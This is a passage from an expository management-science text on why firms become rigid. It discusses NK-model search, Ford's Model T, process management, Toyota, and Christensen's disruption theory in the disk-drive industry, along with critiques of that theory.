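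The number of peaks also depends on how a firm searches. On the furniture shop's landscape, a shop that considers changing two choices at once finds only one peak, because it can go directly from 100 or 001 to 111. Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues (2019), in *Human search in a fitness landscape*, conclude that researchers can't measure a problem's difficulty separately from the method of searching it. They also object to measuring difficulty by the ratio of K to N, because the ratio doesn't show whether a landscape is deceptive or neutral. On a deceptive landscape, most improvements lead away from the best design. On a neutral one, many designs perform equally well, so a firm can drift between them until it finds a way up.

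The basic model also leaves out competition between firms. Bisilkas added it by letting firms lose business to competitors with similar designs. At K = 0, all 100 firms had converged on one design without competition, but with it they ended up with about 88 different designs if customers rewarded even small differences. A firm could also get stuck because competitors already occupied every nearby design. So a researcher who finds varied firms in an industry can't conclude that the landscape is rugged, because the firms may be avoiding each other.

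The most serious objection to assuming blind, one-step search is that people can think about designs they have not tried. A manager at the furniture shop could work out that a large store and self-service would go well together, and test both at once. In a modular firm, a manager who knew which choices belonged together could test the eight designs in each of the four groups, using 32 trials instead of 4,096. The assumption, though reasonable for genes, therefore has to be tested for people.

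Several laboratory experiments have tested how people search such landscapes. Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014), in *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, gave people a search task based on the NK model. Participants stayed close to their current solution after a success and gradually tried more distant ones after failures. The complexity of the task affected their behavior only by changing how often they succeeded or failed. They also tended to explore too much, and stopped looking for small improvements before they had found them all. The usual complaint about organizations is that they explore too little. The difference may be partly because participants had to find the single best combination, so a bad attempt did them little harm, whereas a firm that tries a bad design suffers the consequences.

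People also learn about the structure of the problem as they search. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Searching far away from the lamp-post* (Vuculescu, 2017), participants searched a landscape with a hierarchical structure. In addition to local changes and random jumps, they began to make distant moves based on what they had learned about the landscape. This is good evidence that a one-step search model underestimates individuals, at least on small problems with quick and accurate feedback.

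How widely people search also depends on who appraises their work. *Managing exploration in organizations* (Richter, Janjic and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 444 participants combined ten symbols into pictures for imaginary alien customers. Each game had 40 rounds, with K at 2 or 9, and participants earned money in every round, so exploring had a cost. Those who received regular appraisals from a simulated manager searched for longer and tried more distant combinations, although the feedback told them nothing they didn't already know. The same appraisals from a peer or a subordinate had no effect. The amount of exploration in a firm can thus change quickly without any change in employees' ability.

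Levinthal's 2021 book returns to the point about reasoning by describing a "Mendelian executive," who looks for opportunities deliberately but can reach only those close to the firm's current position. In *Mendelian explorations*, Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) simulated searchers who could see only neighboring designs but sometimes accepted a worse one. With 12 choices that did not interact, a 5 percent chance of accepting a moderate loss lowered performance, because it moved searchers off the only peak. When each choice depended on seven others, searchers who refused every loss soon got stuck, while those who accepted some losses kept improving slowly. Random errors in measuring performance had much the same effect as accepting losses, which supports Levitt and March's suggestion that mistakes can keep an organization exploring.

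So a manager doesn't need to foresee the best design to escape a peak, but the firm does have to put up with worse results for a while. The furniture shop would have to get through a period at 0.60 between opening the large store and introducing self-service.

### Stuck, but still able to search

A firm stuck on a peak has not necessarily lost its capacity to improve. In the basic NK model that capacity never declines, because the firm follows the same search rule throughout. If the furniture shop at 100 faced an entirely new landscape, it would climb as well as a new shop that started from the same design. The tightly coupled organizations in Levinthal's changed environments also search as they always did, but single changes no longer lead them to good designs. March's simulated organization, by contrast, loses its capacity to improve once all its members agree.

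Newcomers can do better than a stuck firm without being better at searching. Suppose eight new shops enter the furniture market, each starting with a different one of the eight designs and always making the best single change. Five of them reach 0.90, two stop at 0.70 and one stays at 0.55. Their average is about 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the established shop. The market and the established shop's abilities have not changed, but the newcomers do better on average because most of them started in better places. So even when newcomers succeed at a firm's old problem under unchanged conditions, the firm may only be stuck, not worse at searching than it was.

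The model needs a further assumption to produce a real loss of capacity, such as that a firm's choices depend more on one another as it ages. In every pattern Rivkin and Siggelkow studied, more interactions meant more peaks, so a firm that carried more and more interactions into each new problem would gain less from the same search effort. The published maps they collected include several of the fund manager Vanguard at different dates. Vanguard had 18 choices with an average K of 2.2 in 1974 and 48 choices with an average K of 3.0 in 1997, so the number of interactions grew from about 40 to 144. That fits the assumption, but Vanguard is a single firm, and the maps don't show whether it found it any harder to improve.

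## Ford's Model T and the productivity dilemma

The Ford Motor Company built the Model T from 1908 to 1927 and lowered its price in most of those years. To cut the price, Ford fitted its machines, factories and jobs so tightly to that one car that it could hardly change any of them separately. William Abernathy, a professor at Harvard Business School, made Ford his main example of the productivity dilemma, his conjecture that what makes a factory efficient in the short term also makes it less able to adapt in the long term.

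### The rise and fall of the Model T

A Model T touring car cost $850 when sales began in October 1908, $360 in 1916 and $290 in the mid-1920s, although the dollar lost more than 40 percent of its value over those years. Output rose from fewer than 20,000 cars in the 1909–10 business year to about 2 million in 1923. The best-known labor saving came in chassis assembly at the Highland Park factory near Detroit. In 1913, assembling a chassis took about 12.5 hours of labor. That year Ford's engineers began moving the chassis past the workers, and by the following spring assembly took 93 minutes.

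Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne fitted a learning curve to the car's price in *Limits of the Learning Curve* (1974). Each time the total number built doubled, the inflation-adjusted price fell by about 15 percent. The total doubled eight times between the 20,000th car and the five-millionth, which Ford built in 1921. On this curve, eight doublings reduce the price to 27 percent of its starting level. The next doubling took three years, until 1924. At the same rate of production, the one after that would have taken until about 1930. Ford therefore had less and less to gain from making the Model T cheaper.

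Buyers also began to want closed cars. The share of new American cars with closed bodies rose from about 10 percent in 1919 to about 85 percent in 1927. The Model T was a light, open car, and a closed body was too heavy for its small engine. General Motors, under Alfred Sloan, offered a range of brands at different price levels, lent buyers money, took their old cars in part payment and kept updating its models. Ford's share of the US car market peaked at about 55 percent in 1921, when General Motors had about 13 percent. By 1925, Ford had about 40 percent and General Motors about 20 percent.

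Ford ended the Model T in May 1927, before its successor, the Model A, was ready for production. The first Model A came off the line that October and sales began in December, but production did not recover until well into 1928. Abernathy and Wayne describe a shutdown that lasted nearly a year and cost about $200 million. Ford replaced some 15,000 machine tools, rebuilt another 25,000 and laid off 60,000 workers in Detroit alone. In 1927, General Motors' market share passed 40 percent and Ford's fell below 10 percent.

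### How cost cutting removed flexibility

Ford brought out eight models between 1903 and 1908. In 1909, Henry Ford announced that the company would build only the Model T, which made it worth buying machines specialized for that car. A general-purpose drill makes one hole at a time in any engine. Ford installed machines that drilled dozens of holes in a Model T engine block at once but were of little use for any other engine.

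Suppose such a machine costs $60,000 and saves two cents an engine. At 2 million engines a year, that is $40,000, so the machine pays for itself in 18 months. A firm that redesigns its engine every year would lose money on one. Once a firm owns one, it has a new reason to keep the engine's design unchanged, because moving a single hole would end the saving. The machine and the fixed design therefore make each other more valuable.

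Ford then took over work its suppliers had done, acquiring or building blast furnaces, sawmills, a glass plant and a railroad. Abernathy and Wayne report that Ford's capital investment rose from 11 cents per dollar of sales in 1913 to 22 cents in 1921. Changing materials would have left Ford's own plants idle, whereas a carmaker that bought its materials could have changed suppliers.

Jobs also became narrower. A worker who fitted the same part all day needed little training, but learned little about the rest of the car. The moving line set the pace, so Ford needed fewer people to plan and supervise the work. Salaried staff fell from nearly 5 percent of employees in 1913 to less than 2 percent in 1921. This reduced overheads, but probably also left fewer people who could have designed a different car or worked out how to build it.

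High volume alone did not require all this. The historian David Hounshell describes in *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984) how Chevrolet, General Motors' low-priced brand, made more use of general-purpose machines than Ford did. William Knudsen, who ran Chevrolet, had organized production at Ford until 1921. Chevrolet was building about a million cars a year when it switched from a four-cylinder to a six-cylinder engine in late 1928, and the changeover took about three weeks. Ford's changeover was harder because almost every part of the Model A was new, but also partly because Ford had put off smaller changes.

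### How much of this was Henry Ford?

Henry Ford and his family owned the whole company from 1919, and he didn't want to replace the Model T. In January 1926 Ernest Kanzler, a senior executive, sent him a long memorandum arguing for a new car. Kanzler was out of the company within months.

Once Henry Ford changed his mind, the company seems to have been still able to develop a good new car. Its engineers designed the Model A in roughly a year, and it sold well. By 1929 the company had about 31 percent of the market, level with General Motors. In 1932 it introduced a low-priced car with a V8 engine, which competitors had thought too expensive to mass-produce. Ford's share fell to about 21 percent in 1933, but by then the Depression had begun and Henry Ford was still in charge, so the decline doesn't show what the Model T years had done to the firm.

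The Model T case is good evidence that efficiency can raise the cost of changing a product. It can't establish that efficiency made Ford's people worse at designing cars, or that a different owner would also have waited until 1927 to replace the Model T. A single firm also can't show how common the problem is.

### From product innovation to process innovation

Abernathy and James Utterback turned the pattern into a general model in the 1970s. In the early, "fluid" phase of an industry, firms sell very different products and nobody knows which features customers will want. Early American carmakers, for example, offered steam, electric and gasoline cars. Because designs change often, firms can't use specialized equipment and rely instead on general-purpose machines and skilled workers.

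Then a dominant design emerges, a combination of features that most customers come to expect and most firms adopt. The Model T helped establish one for cars. After that, product innovation slows, and firms compete by improving how they make the product. In the final, "specific" phase, product and process fit each other so closely that changing either is expensive, and innovation in both slows.

Abernathy's *The Productivity Dilemma* (1978) applied this model to the car industry. He studied "productive units," such as an engine plant together with the engine it makes, rather than whole firms. A company with one rigid plant can still build another, so a rigid unit does not necessarily make the firm rigid. Abernathy doubted that a unit could pursue efficiency and innovation at the same time, and he linked economic decline in the industry directly to efforts to raise productivity.

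The model alone doesn't show that firms lose the ability to improve, because product innovation would also slow if good ideas were running out. The sequence also isn't universal. Restaurants and some kinds of software never settle into the late phase, and a new technology can return a mature industry to its early phase.

Benner and Tushman (2015), in *Reflections on the 2013 Decade Award*, describe one way firms can bring on the rigidity of the late phase at the wrong time. In the 1980s and 1990s, many companies adopted process management, which means mapping each procedure, removing wasteful steps and making everyone follow the result. Consultants recommended it for every company at every stage, and its use spread from factories to product development. If the productivity dilemma is real, process management should hurt innovation most where technology is changing.

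### Paint and photography

Mary Benner and Michael Tushman tested this in *Process management and technological innovation* (2002), a study of firms in the paint and photography industries from 1980 to 1999. They measured process management by counting each firm's certifications under ISO 9000, a set of standards introduced in 1987. To be certified, a firm must satisfy an outside auditor that it has documented its procedures and follows them. Benner and Tushman measured exploration by how much each new patent built on knowledge the firm had used in earlier patents.

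In both industries, firms with more certifications produced more patents that built on their existing knowledge, and these made up a larger share of their patents. In photography, which was moving from film to digital, the larger share did not come only from adding minor inventions. The number of patents based entirely on knowledge new to the firm also fell significantly, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Even patents based on up to nearly 40 percent familiar knowledge gave way to those based on 80 percent or more. The effect was weaker in paint, where firms were mainly trying to cut costs and reduce solvents.

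So exploitation crowded out exploration, as March's theory predicts, though the study doesn't prove certification was the cause. A photography firm that had already decided to concentrate on film would have had reason both to certify its film plants and to patent improvements to film. Benner also told the magazine that a company that manages its patenting as a process may start to judge it by the number of patents, and then file more patents on smaller inventions. This could explain some of the increase in patents that built on old knowledge.

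Evidence from new products supports the same conclusion. *Dynamic or static capabilities?* examined product development in photography over a decade of the shift to digital technology and found that process management weakened firms' response to the change, especially among incumbents.

Neither study can show whether engineers became worse at exploring or their managers stopped rewarding it. *Perspectives on the productivity dilemma* (Adler, Benner et al., 2009) describes an experiment by Tilcsik (2008) that comes closer. Industrial engineers randomly assigned to ISO 9000 training became more efficient but less creative. The effect was larger on uncertain tasks and remained stable over three years. Random assignment rules out the explanation that less creative engineers chose the training. But Tilcsik attributed the change partly to weaker intrinsic motivation, so the engineers may have become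 less willing to explore as well as less able.

The popular company stories about process management are much weaker evidence. Motorola invented Six Sigma, a program for reducing defects through statistical measurement, and later failed to follow its successful RAZR phone with anything comparable. 3M adopted Six Sigma under one chief executive, and the next one blamed it for harming creativity. Benner and Tushman retell both stories without claiming that Six Sigma caused either outcome, and they note that Apple's iPhone hurt many phone makers.

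### Toyota

Toyota was one of the world's most efficient carmakers but not one of the most rigid, so efficiency does not necessarily cause rigidity. The clearest evidence of its efficiency comes from a factory in Fremont, California, that General Motors closed in 1982. Toyota and General Motors reopened it two years later as a joint venture called NUMMI, with Toyota's production methods and mostly the same workers. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), Womack, Jones and Roos estimated that NUMMI needed 19 hours of labor for a standard set of assembly tasks, while a General Motors plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31 and had almost three times as many defects per car.

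NUMMI was also good at changing models. *Flexibility Versus Efficiency?*, a case study of its changeovers, argues that a plant can become more flexible and more efficient at the same time. NUMMI used routines for changing other routines, which the study calls metaroutines. Production workers and suppliers helped prepare each new model, and some workers moved temporarily from the line to a team that planned the new jobs. The study adds that these methods depended on training and on trust between workers and managers, so a plant that copied only the procedures might not get the same result.

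Toyota also learned to change the part a machine made without losing much production time, whereas Ford had kept its machines efficient by never changing the part. A press stamps body panels with a heavy metal form called a die, and in the 1940s changing the die could take a full day. If a change takes 24 hours, the press must make the same part for 216 hours, or nine days without a break, to keep changeovers to a tenth of its working time. By the late 1950s Toyota had cut the change to three minutes, so 27 minutes of production was enough.

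Another problem with efficient factories is that people learn little when everything goes to plan, and stocks of spare parts hide whatever does go wrong. If the door press breaks, for example, a pile of finished doors keeps the line running, so fixing the press properly is less urgent. Toyota reduces these stocks on purpose to expose the weak points. Adler and colleagues call this deliberate perturbation. They argue that a tightly controlled process helps because people can see the effect of a disturbance more clearly when little else changes. The disturbance is useful only if someone investigates it, and they compare this to a software crash, after which a user can either restart the computer or find the bug.

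This suggests that the most damaging routines are those that hide problems, tie equipment to one design or leave workers no part in changing the method. Standard procedures don't have to do any of these things. At Toyota, workers can compare a problem with a definite written standard and then revise the standard. Toyota also makes exceptions to its own rule about stocks. According to Ivey Business Journal's *Rethinking Productivity*, reserve stocks and close knowledge of its suppliers helped the company through the early part of the pandemic chip shortage, and in 2021 it overtook General Motors as the largest seller of cars in the United States.

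Toyota is a strong counterexample to the claim that efficiency and adaptation are incompatible, but mostly for one kind of adaptation. Sidney Winter, who contributed to Adler and colleagues' paper, defends routines by comparing them to a musician's practice, which makes improvisation possible. But he also repeats an IBM research director's joke that there was no innovation in semiconductors because the industry kept doing the same thing over and over. Winter suspects that something similar may be true of Toyota, whose results have been impressive but not necessarily bold.

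Toyota's larger changes came from outside its factory routines. Senior managers started the Prius hybrid project in 1993, and the team kept going after the first engine failed to start and a later prototype moved only a few hundred yards. The company was slower with fully electric cars, which made up about 1 percent of its sales in 2023. People still disagree about whether that was rigidity or a sensible bet on hybrids, which were selling well.

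## Hard disk drives and the innovator's dilemma

The leading makers of hard disk drives in the 1980s, unlike Ford with its Model T machinery, could build the smaller drives that later displaced their own. One of them, Seagate, showed customers working prototypes two years before its main new competitor shipped anything. Clayton Christensen, who taught at Harvard Business School, used these firms to argue that good management can cause a company to lose its market. A firm that listens to its customers and invests in what they ask for can miss a product they don't want yet. He called this the innovator's dilemma.

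A hard disk drive stores a computer's data magnetically on spinning disks. Of the 17 firms that made them in 1976, all except IBM had failed or been acquired by 1995. Another 129 firms entered the industry in those years, and 109 of them failed too. Christensen, who wrote *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), first suspected that the technology had changed too fast for established firms to keep up. To test this, he compiled the specifications of every drive introduced between 1975 and 1994 and worked out which firms had led each change.

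The data did not support his suspicion. Established firms led every sustaining innovation, meaning those that gave existing customers more of what they already valued. Some of these changes were very difficult. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million developing thin-film recording heads, which pack data more densely. Of the roughly sixty firms that entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, only four used thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed. The established firms fell behind on smaller drives, which were technically easy and used mostly standard parts.

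### How a worse product takes over a market

Christensen's mechanism begins with overshoot, which means that products improve faster than customers need. In 1974, a typical mainframe, the large central computer of a big organization, came with about 130 megabytes of disk capacity. Over the next fifteen years, the capacity that mainframe users wanted grew by 15 percent a year, while the capacity of the average new 14-inch drive grew by 22 percent a year. At those rates, after ten years users want about four times as much capacity, and the average new drive holds about seven times as much.

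Someone then offers a product that is worse by the usual standard but has other attractions. In 1981, the makers of minicomputers, which were smaller than mainframes and stood beside a desk, used 8-inch drives. The new 5.25-inch drives looked like this in comparison:

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
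| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

Minicomputer makers had no use for the 5.25-inch drive, but it suited the makers of desktop personal computers, who needed something small and could not spend $3,000 on storage. The first firms to sell the drive found these customers by trial and error, offering it to anyone who would buy it.

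The leading firms don't follow, because they spend first on what their best customers want. By early 1985, engineers at Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, had built a 3.5-inch one. Seagate's marketers showed it to the desktop computer makers and resellers the company already supplied. These customers wanted 40 or 60 megabytes for their next machines, but the small drive held 20 and cost more per megabyte. The program manager lowered his sales forecast, and the executives canceled the project because Seagate could earn more by having the same engineers improve 5.25-inch drives. Conner Peripherals, started by people from Seagate and another drive maker, began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987, mainly for portable computers, and took in $113 million in its first year. Seagate followed in early 1988, by which time the industry had sold nearly $750 million of 3.5-inch drives.

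New markets also start too small to interest a large firm. Suppose a new market is worth $30 million a year. Capturing all of it would increase the size of a firm with sales of $500 million by 6 percent, while a start-up with sales of $5 million would become seven times as large.

Finally, the newcomer improves its product and moves up into the main market. In 1980, a 5.25-inch drive held at most 10 megabytes, and minicomputer makers wanted at least 40. The capacity of 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50 percent a year and the need of minicomputer users by about 25 percent. The two meet after t years, where

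10 × 1.5^t = 40 × 1.25^t

This gives t = ln 4 / ln 1.2, or about 7.6 years. If the need had grown by 40 percent a year, as fast as the capacity of the 8-inch drives, the newcomers would have taken about 20 years to reach it. They could win the minicomputer market long before they matched the best 8-inch drives, because customers no longer needed that much capacity.

Christensen found similar events at several changes of drive size.

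| New drive | First sold | First main market | What happened to the established makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch | 1978–80 | Minicomputers | Two-thirds of 14-inch makers never introduced one, and the rest were about two years late. All of them eventually left the industry. |
| 5.25-inch | 1980 | Desktop computers | By 1985, half of the 8-inch makers had introduced one. |
| 3.5-inch | 1984 | Portable computers | By 1988, 35 percent of the established 5.25-inch makers had introduced one. |
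| 2.5-inch | 1989 | Notebook computers | Conner, by then established, had 95 percent of the market by the end of 1990. |
| 1.8-inch | 1992 | Portable heart monitors | Entrants had 98 percent of the market in 1995. |

Two years after the first 8-inch drive appeared, four of the six firms making them were entrants. At the same point for 5.25-inch drives, 80 percent of the firms were entrants.

Established firms did well with the 2.5-inch drive because the customers who bought their 3.5-inch drives for laptops wanted a smaller, lighter version for notebooks. This is some of Christensen's best evidence, because this change in size was much like the others and only the customers' wishes differed. But he had few transitions to study, and he explained them after he knew how they turned out.

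### Three explanations for the delay

According to Christensen, a firm's customers direct its spending. Economists already had a simpler explanation, that a firm doesn't want to compete with itself. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace its old ones. Economists call this the replacement effect, and they call a firm's loss of existing sales to its own new product cannibalization.

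Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year from its old drive and would earn $12 million if it added a new one. It gains only $2 million a year by innovating, so it will not spend as much on the new drive as a newcomer with no old sales would. The threat of competition can reverse this. Suppose an entrant that introduced the new drive first would earn $4 million a year and cut the firm's profit to $5 million. If the firm can keep the entrant out by moving first, it will earn $12 million a year instead of $5 million. That gain of $7 million is larger than the $4 million the entrant would earn by entering. Economists call the firm's motive to move first preemption. So the replacement effect does not guarantee that established firms will be slow to innovate, and researchers have to measure which force is stronger.

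Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark offered a third explanation in *Architectural Innovation* (1990), that established firms invest in the new product but misunderstand it. They studied makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. By the mid-1980s the industry had gone through five generations of aligners. A different firm led each one, even though the established firms usually invested heavily in the next generation.

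One of those firms, Kasper Instruments, made contact aligners, in which a patterned mask touches the wafer. The next generation of aligners kept a narrow gap between the mask and the wafer during printing. The parts were much the same, but the gap had to be so accurate that the mechanism controlling it affected the rest of the machine in new ways. Kasper's engineers treated the new machine as a modified contact aligner. When it performed badly, they blamed customer errors, and when Canon brought out a successful one, they inspected it and concluded that it was a copy of theirs. Henderson and Clark argue that a firm builds its knowledge of how parts fit together into its departments and habits of communication, where nobody thinks to question it.

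This explanation fits disk drives less well. The 8-inch drives that 14-inch makers introduced in 1981 performed almost identically to the entrants' average, and from 1979 to 1983 the two groups improved their drives at very similar rates. Knowledge of the old architecture evidently hadn't misled the 14-inch makers' engineers. But the comparison leaves out the two-thirds of 14-inch makers that never introduced an 8-inch drive, and they might have built worse ones.

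The influence of customers is harder to separate from cannibalization, because either would lead an established firm to wait. Christensen doubted that cannibalization first caused the delay, because the first 3.5-inch drives went mostly into portable computers and took few sales from 5.25-inch drives. He argued that cannibalization became a real problem only for firms that waited until the new drives were competing in their existing market.

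### How much of the delay came from cannibalization?

In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) measured these forces using data on drive makers from 1981 to 1998, focusing on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He found that cannibalization explains at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants.

Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers substituted one drive size for the other, which determines how many sales the new drive would take from the old one. He then estimated production costs and calculated what a firm would earn with any given number of competitors. Finally, he estimated the innovation costs that best explained when firms adopted the new drive, entered the market or left it. With this model, he could remove one force at a time and see how the gap changed.

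Igami (2013), an earlier version of the paper, describes these simulations in detail. In the basic model, the share of entrants that had adopted the new drive exceeded the share of incumbents that had done so by an average of 10.3 percentage points over the early years. This gap fell to 5.3 points when Igami removed cannibalization by splitting each incumbent into one firm that made old drives and another that was free to make new ones. Without preemption, the gap rose to 16.5 points, so incumbents would have waited even longer if they had not feared competitors.

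The simulations also count against the idea that established firms are slow because they are less capable. Adopting the new drive cost an incumbent less than half of what it cost an entrant, and with equal costs the gap would have grown to 51.7 points. But Igami notes that the entrants' figure includes the cost of entering the industry, most of which they could recover by selling the business. Without that part, entrants may have been better than incumbents at the innovation itself.

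The 57 percent estimate has two limitations. Igami chose the one transition in which both sizes competed directly in desktop computers, so cannibalization probably mattered more there than when 8-inch drives first appeared. He also assumed that every firm correctly foresaw how demand would grow. Seagate's managers clearly did not, and because his model leaves out forecasting errors, he has to attribute their delay to other causes. The result is good evidence that profits alone could have produced much of the delay, but it doesn't rule out a separate influence from customers.

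### Experienced incumbents

In *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches*, King and Tucci (2002) studied 174 organizations that made disk drives between 1976 and 1995, and found that firms with more production and sales experience were more likely to enter new markets. If serving existing customers made firms rigid, the most experienced should have been the least likely to enter. King and Tucci estimate that a firm with experience one standard deviation above average had almost twice the odds of entering the next drive size in a given year. Firms generally increased their sales by entering. King and Tucci infer that managers entered when their firm's experience gave it an advantage.

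This is strong evidence against the idea that experience in itself makes firms inert. It is weaker evidence against Christensen, because King and Tucci compared incumbents with one another, not with entrants. The most experienced firms may have moved before other incumbents but after the entrants.

King and Tucci also tested whether firms get better at changing with practice, as Levitt and March's view of learning as a skill suggests. After accounting for other differences, they found that firms that had already moved into one new drive size were no more likely to enter another. If anything, these firms were slightly less likely to do so, perhaps because some had barely survived the previous change.

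Incumbents did not always lose. In Igami's data, the number of incumbents making both old and new drives peaked at seven, and the number of entrants making only the new drive peaked at ten. By 1998, four of those incumbents and three of the entrants were left. Seagate bought Conner in 1996. Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory* recounts that Jill Lepore, a Harvard historian, checked Christensen's case studies for *The New Yorker* in 2014 and found several weaknesses in them.

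### The 77 cases

A broader version of the theory, no longer limited to disk drives, defines a disruptive innovation as a product that is at first worse for the main customers, starts in a low-end or new market, and improves until it takes the main one. Christensen and Michael Raynor illustrated it with cases from many industries, and argued that historical cases would test it better than crude statistics. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh ran such a test in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They asked 79 experts about 77 cases from Christensen's first two books on the theory, and did not mention disruption until the end of each interview.

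| Element of the theory | Cases in which experts found it missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their product | 24 (31%) | Local butchers before the big meatpacking plants |
| The improvement exceeded customers' needs | 60 (78%) | Surgery before endoscopy |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 30 (39%) | Postal services facing email |
| Incumbents floundered | 29 (38%) | Department stores facing catalog sales |

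Only seven cases, or 9 percent, had all four elements. Salesforce, QuickBooks and Amazon were among the good fits. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the element as present, which favored the theory.

The total is low mostly because experts found overshoot in only 17 cases. At most 17 could therefore have passed the whole test, and seven did. The wording of the question may have contributed, because King and Baatartogtokh asked whether products were improving faster than most customers could absorb. A newcomer with a low-priced product needs only some overserved customers at the bottom of the market, and one that sells to people who never bought the product before may need none. The figure of 78 percent is therefore a weak argument against a cautious version of the theory, but a strong one against Christensen and Raynor's claim that improvement "almost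 always" outruns what customers in any part of the market can use.

The cases where incumbents could not respond matter more here. Christensen claimed that firms fail despite having the abilities they need. But American law schools could not move most of their teaching online without losing their accreditation. Timber companies never had the ability to make plastics, because knowing about forests and sawmills is of little help in making them, so their case is not an example of an organization losing an ability.

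King and Baatartogtokh suggest other causes for many of the failures. American steel companies had promised pensions and health care they could no longer afford. In at least 40 percent of the cases, changed conditions favored a few very large firms. Ice-cooled railroad cars, for example, let a few big meatpackers supply the whole country.

In at least 30 percent of the cases, there were so many new entrants that some were bound to find the best business model. For example, when highways spread across the United States after the Second World War, hundreds of restaurant chains tried different formats. Older chains did too, but McDonald's and Burger King found better formats. March's second model describes this kind of race, in which one good competitor faces so many others that the luckiest of them beats it.

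### Forecasts that failed

A theory that fits past cases should also help with new ones, but several of Christensen's forecasts were wrong. The clearest example is his forecast about the 1.8-inch drive. In 1995, he and Joseph Bower wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that disk drive companies were ignoring it, as they had ignored earlier small drives, and that newcomers would displace firms that stayed with the 2.5-inch size. When Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner, disagreed in print, they answered that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against."

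Marks was right. The 1.8-inch drive did find new uses, including Apple's first iPods, but Toshiba, an established maker, supplied those drives. Flash memory later replaced them, and manufacturers no longer make them. The 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives still dominate the industry. The early steps of Christensen's mechanism took place, but the small drive never moved up into the main market.

Christensen and Raynor also predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging, but older kinds of imaging improved quickly and ultrasound stayed in specialized uses such as prenatal care. The theory depends on the new technology improving fast enough to reach the main market, which is hard to know in advance. Sood and Tellis found that technologies tend to improve in irregular spurts with long pauses between them. Gas-discharge lighting, for instance, fell behind arc-discharge lighting and regained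 the lead after almost 20 years. The disk drive calculation relies on smooth growth rates, which may be unusual.

### The defenders' replies

In 2016, *MIT Sloan Management Review* published several responses in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, including ones by Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman. Vázquez Sampere objected that more than 40 articles had already tested or challenged the theory, that the theory has more than four elements, and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries.

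The number of earlier articles does not affect whether the 77 cases fit. The objection about elements fails if the four that King and Baatartogtokh chose are necessary, because adding requirements cannot increase the number of cases that meet them all. The objection about experts is stronger. With roughly one expert per case, any single verdict could be wrong. Correcting random mistakes would not turn seven fitting cases into a majority, but a shared misreading of the question about overshoot could have affected dozens of answers in the same way.

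*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) defends the theory by describing how exceptions have improved it. Some entrants began in entirely new markets instead of at the bottom of an existing one, so the theory now distinguishes new-market from low-end disruption. Executives who saw an innovation as a threat spent more on it than those who saw it as an opportunity, but other habits could still stop them from adopting it. Some incumbents survived by setting up a separate unit with its own processes and the freedom to pursue the new market. In a study of newspapers facing digital media, the one that kept its lead had set up such a unit from the start.

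The claim that separate units help holds up best, partly because it agrees with Igami's simulation. The simulation removed cannibalization by splitting each incumbent into an old business and a new one, and the new one adopted the small drive much sooner. But the newspaper study has few cases, and a firm that sets up a separate unit may also be better managed in other ways.

Revising a theory to account for exceptions is normal, but it becomes a problem if every failed forecast can be explained away. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, gives the iPhone as an example. Christensen at first doubted its prospects, and later classified it as disruptive to personal computers instead of to other phones. King accepts that disruption sometimes happens as Christensen described it, but thinks it is rare.

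Christensen and colleagues also rightly complain that people use "disruption" for any new threat. They counted 66,773 general-interest articles that used the theory's terms between 1993 and 2016, compared with 133 in management journals. Scholars have not settled the meaning either. Konno (2026) examined 149 documents on the subject, listed the unresolved issues and proposed a new definition. The theory is most useful as a warning that a firm's best customers can be a poor guide to its future, and it is much less reliable for predicting which firms will fail.

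### Choosing the old customers

Christensen came close to describing a lost ability when he wrote that each leading firm had found new markets for a new product when it entered the industry, but apparently could not do it again. The evidence for this is thin. Most entrants failed, so entrants as a group could have found new markets because many firms tried, even if no single firm was especially good at it. Seagate took its 3.5-inch prototype to its existing customers. Searching hard for new customers and failing would suggest a lost ability, but Seagate did not search hard.

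The established firms were still excellent at solving problems their customers cared about. They developed thin-film heads, which newcomers could not afford to attempt, and they took over the 2.5-inch market within about a year. Once they decided to make the smaller drives, they made them as well as anyone.

Seagate's decision was also reasonable at the time, because its customers wanted more capacity and 5.25-inch drives brought in more money. Waiting can be the best plan even when a firm knows that the new technology will win. In the formal model in *Disruptive Timing*, an incumbent that switches gives up what it has learned about the old technology, so it may do best to let the entrant take some of the market, then switch later and share the rest. *Disruptive Timing* argues that incumbents survive in this way far more often than the original theory suggests.

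If a firm's customers and profits cause the problem, the same people should choose differently at another firm, and in this industry many did. Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004), in *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, studied disk drive start-ups whose founders had left established drive makers. The more capable the parent firm was when the founders left, the more knowledge the start-up had. Conner's founders had learned the business at the firms they went on to challenge. Because they had no 5.25-inch sales to protect, they could see the value of a 3.5-inch drive without being better engineers than their former colleagues.

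Photolithography is a better place to look for a real loss of ability. In a 1993 study of the same aligner makers, Henderson found that established firms' research on radically new machines produced significantly less for a given effort than entrants' research did. A separate budget would not have been enough to help Kasper, because its engineers mistook the new machine in front of them for an old one.

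## Firm age and innovation

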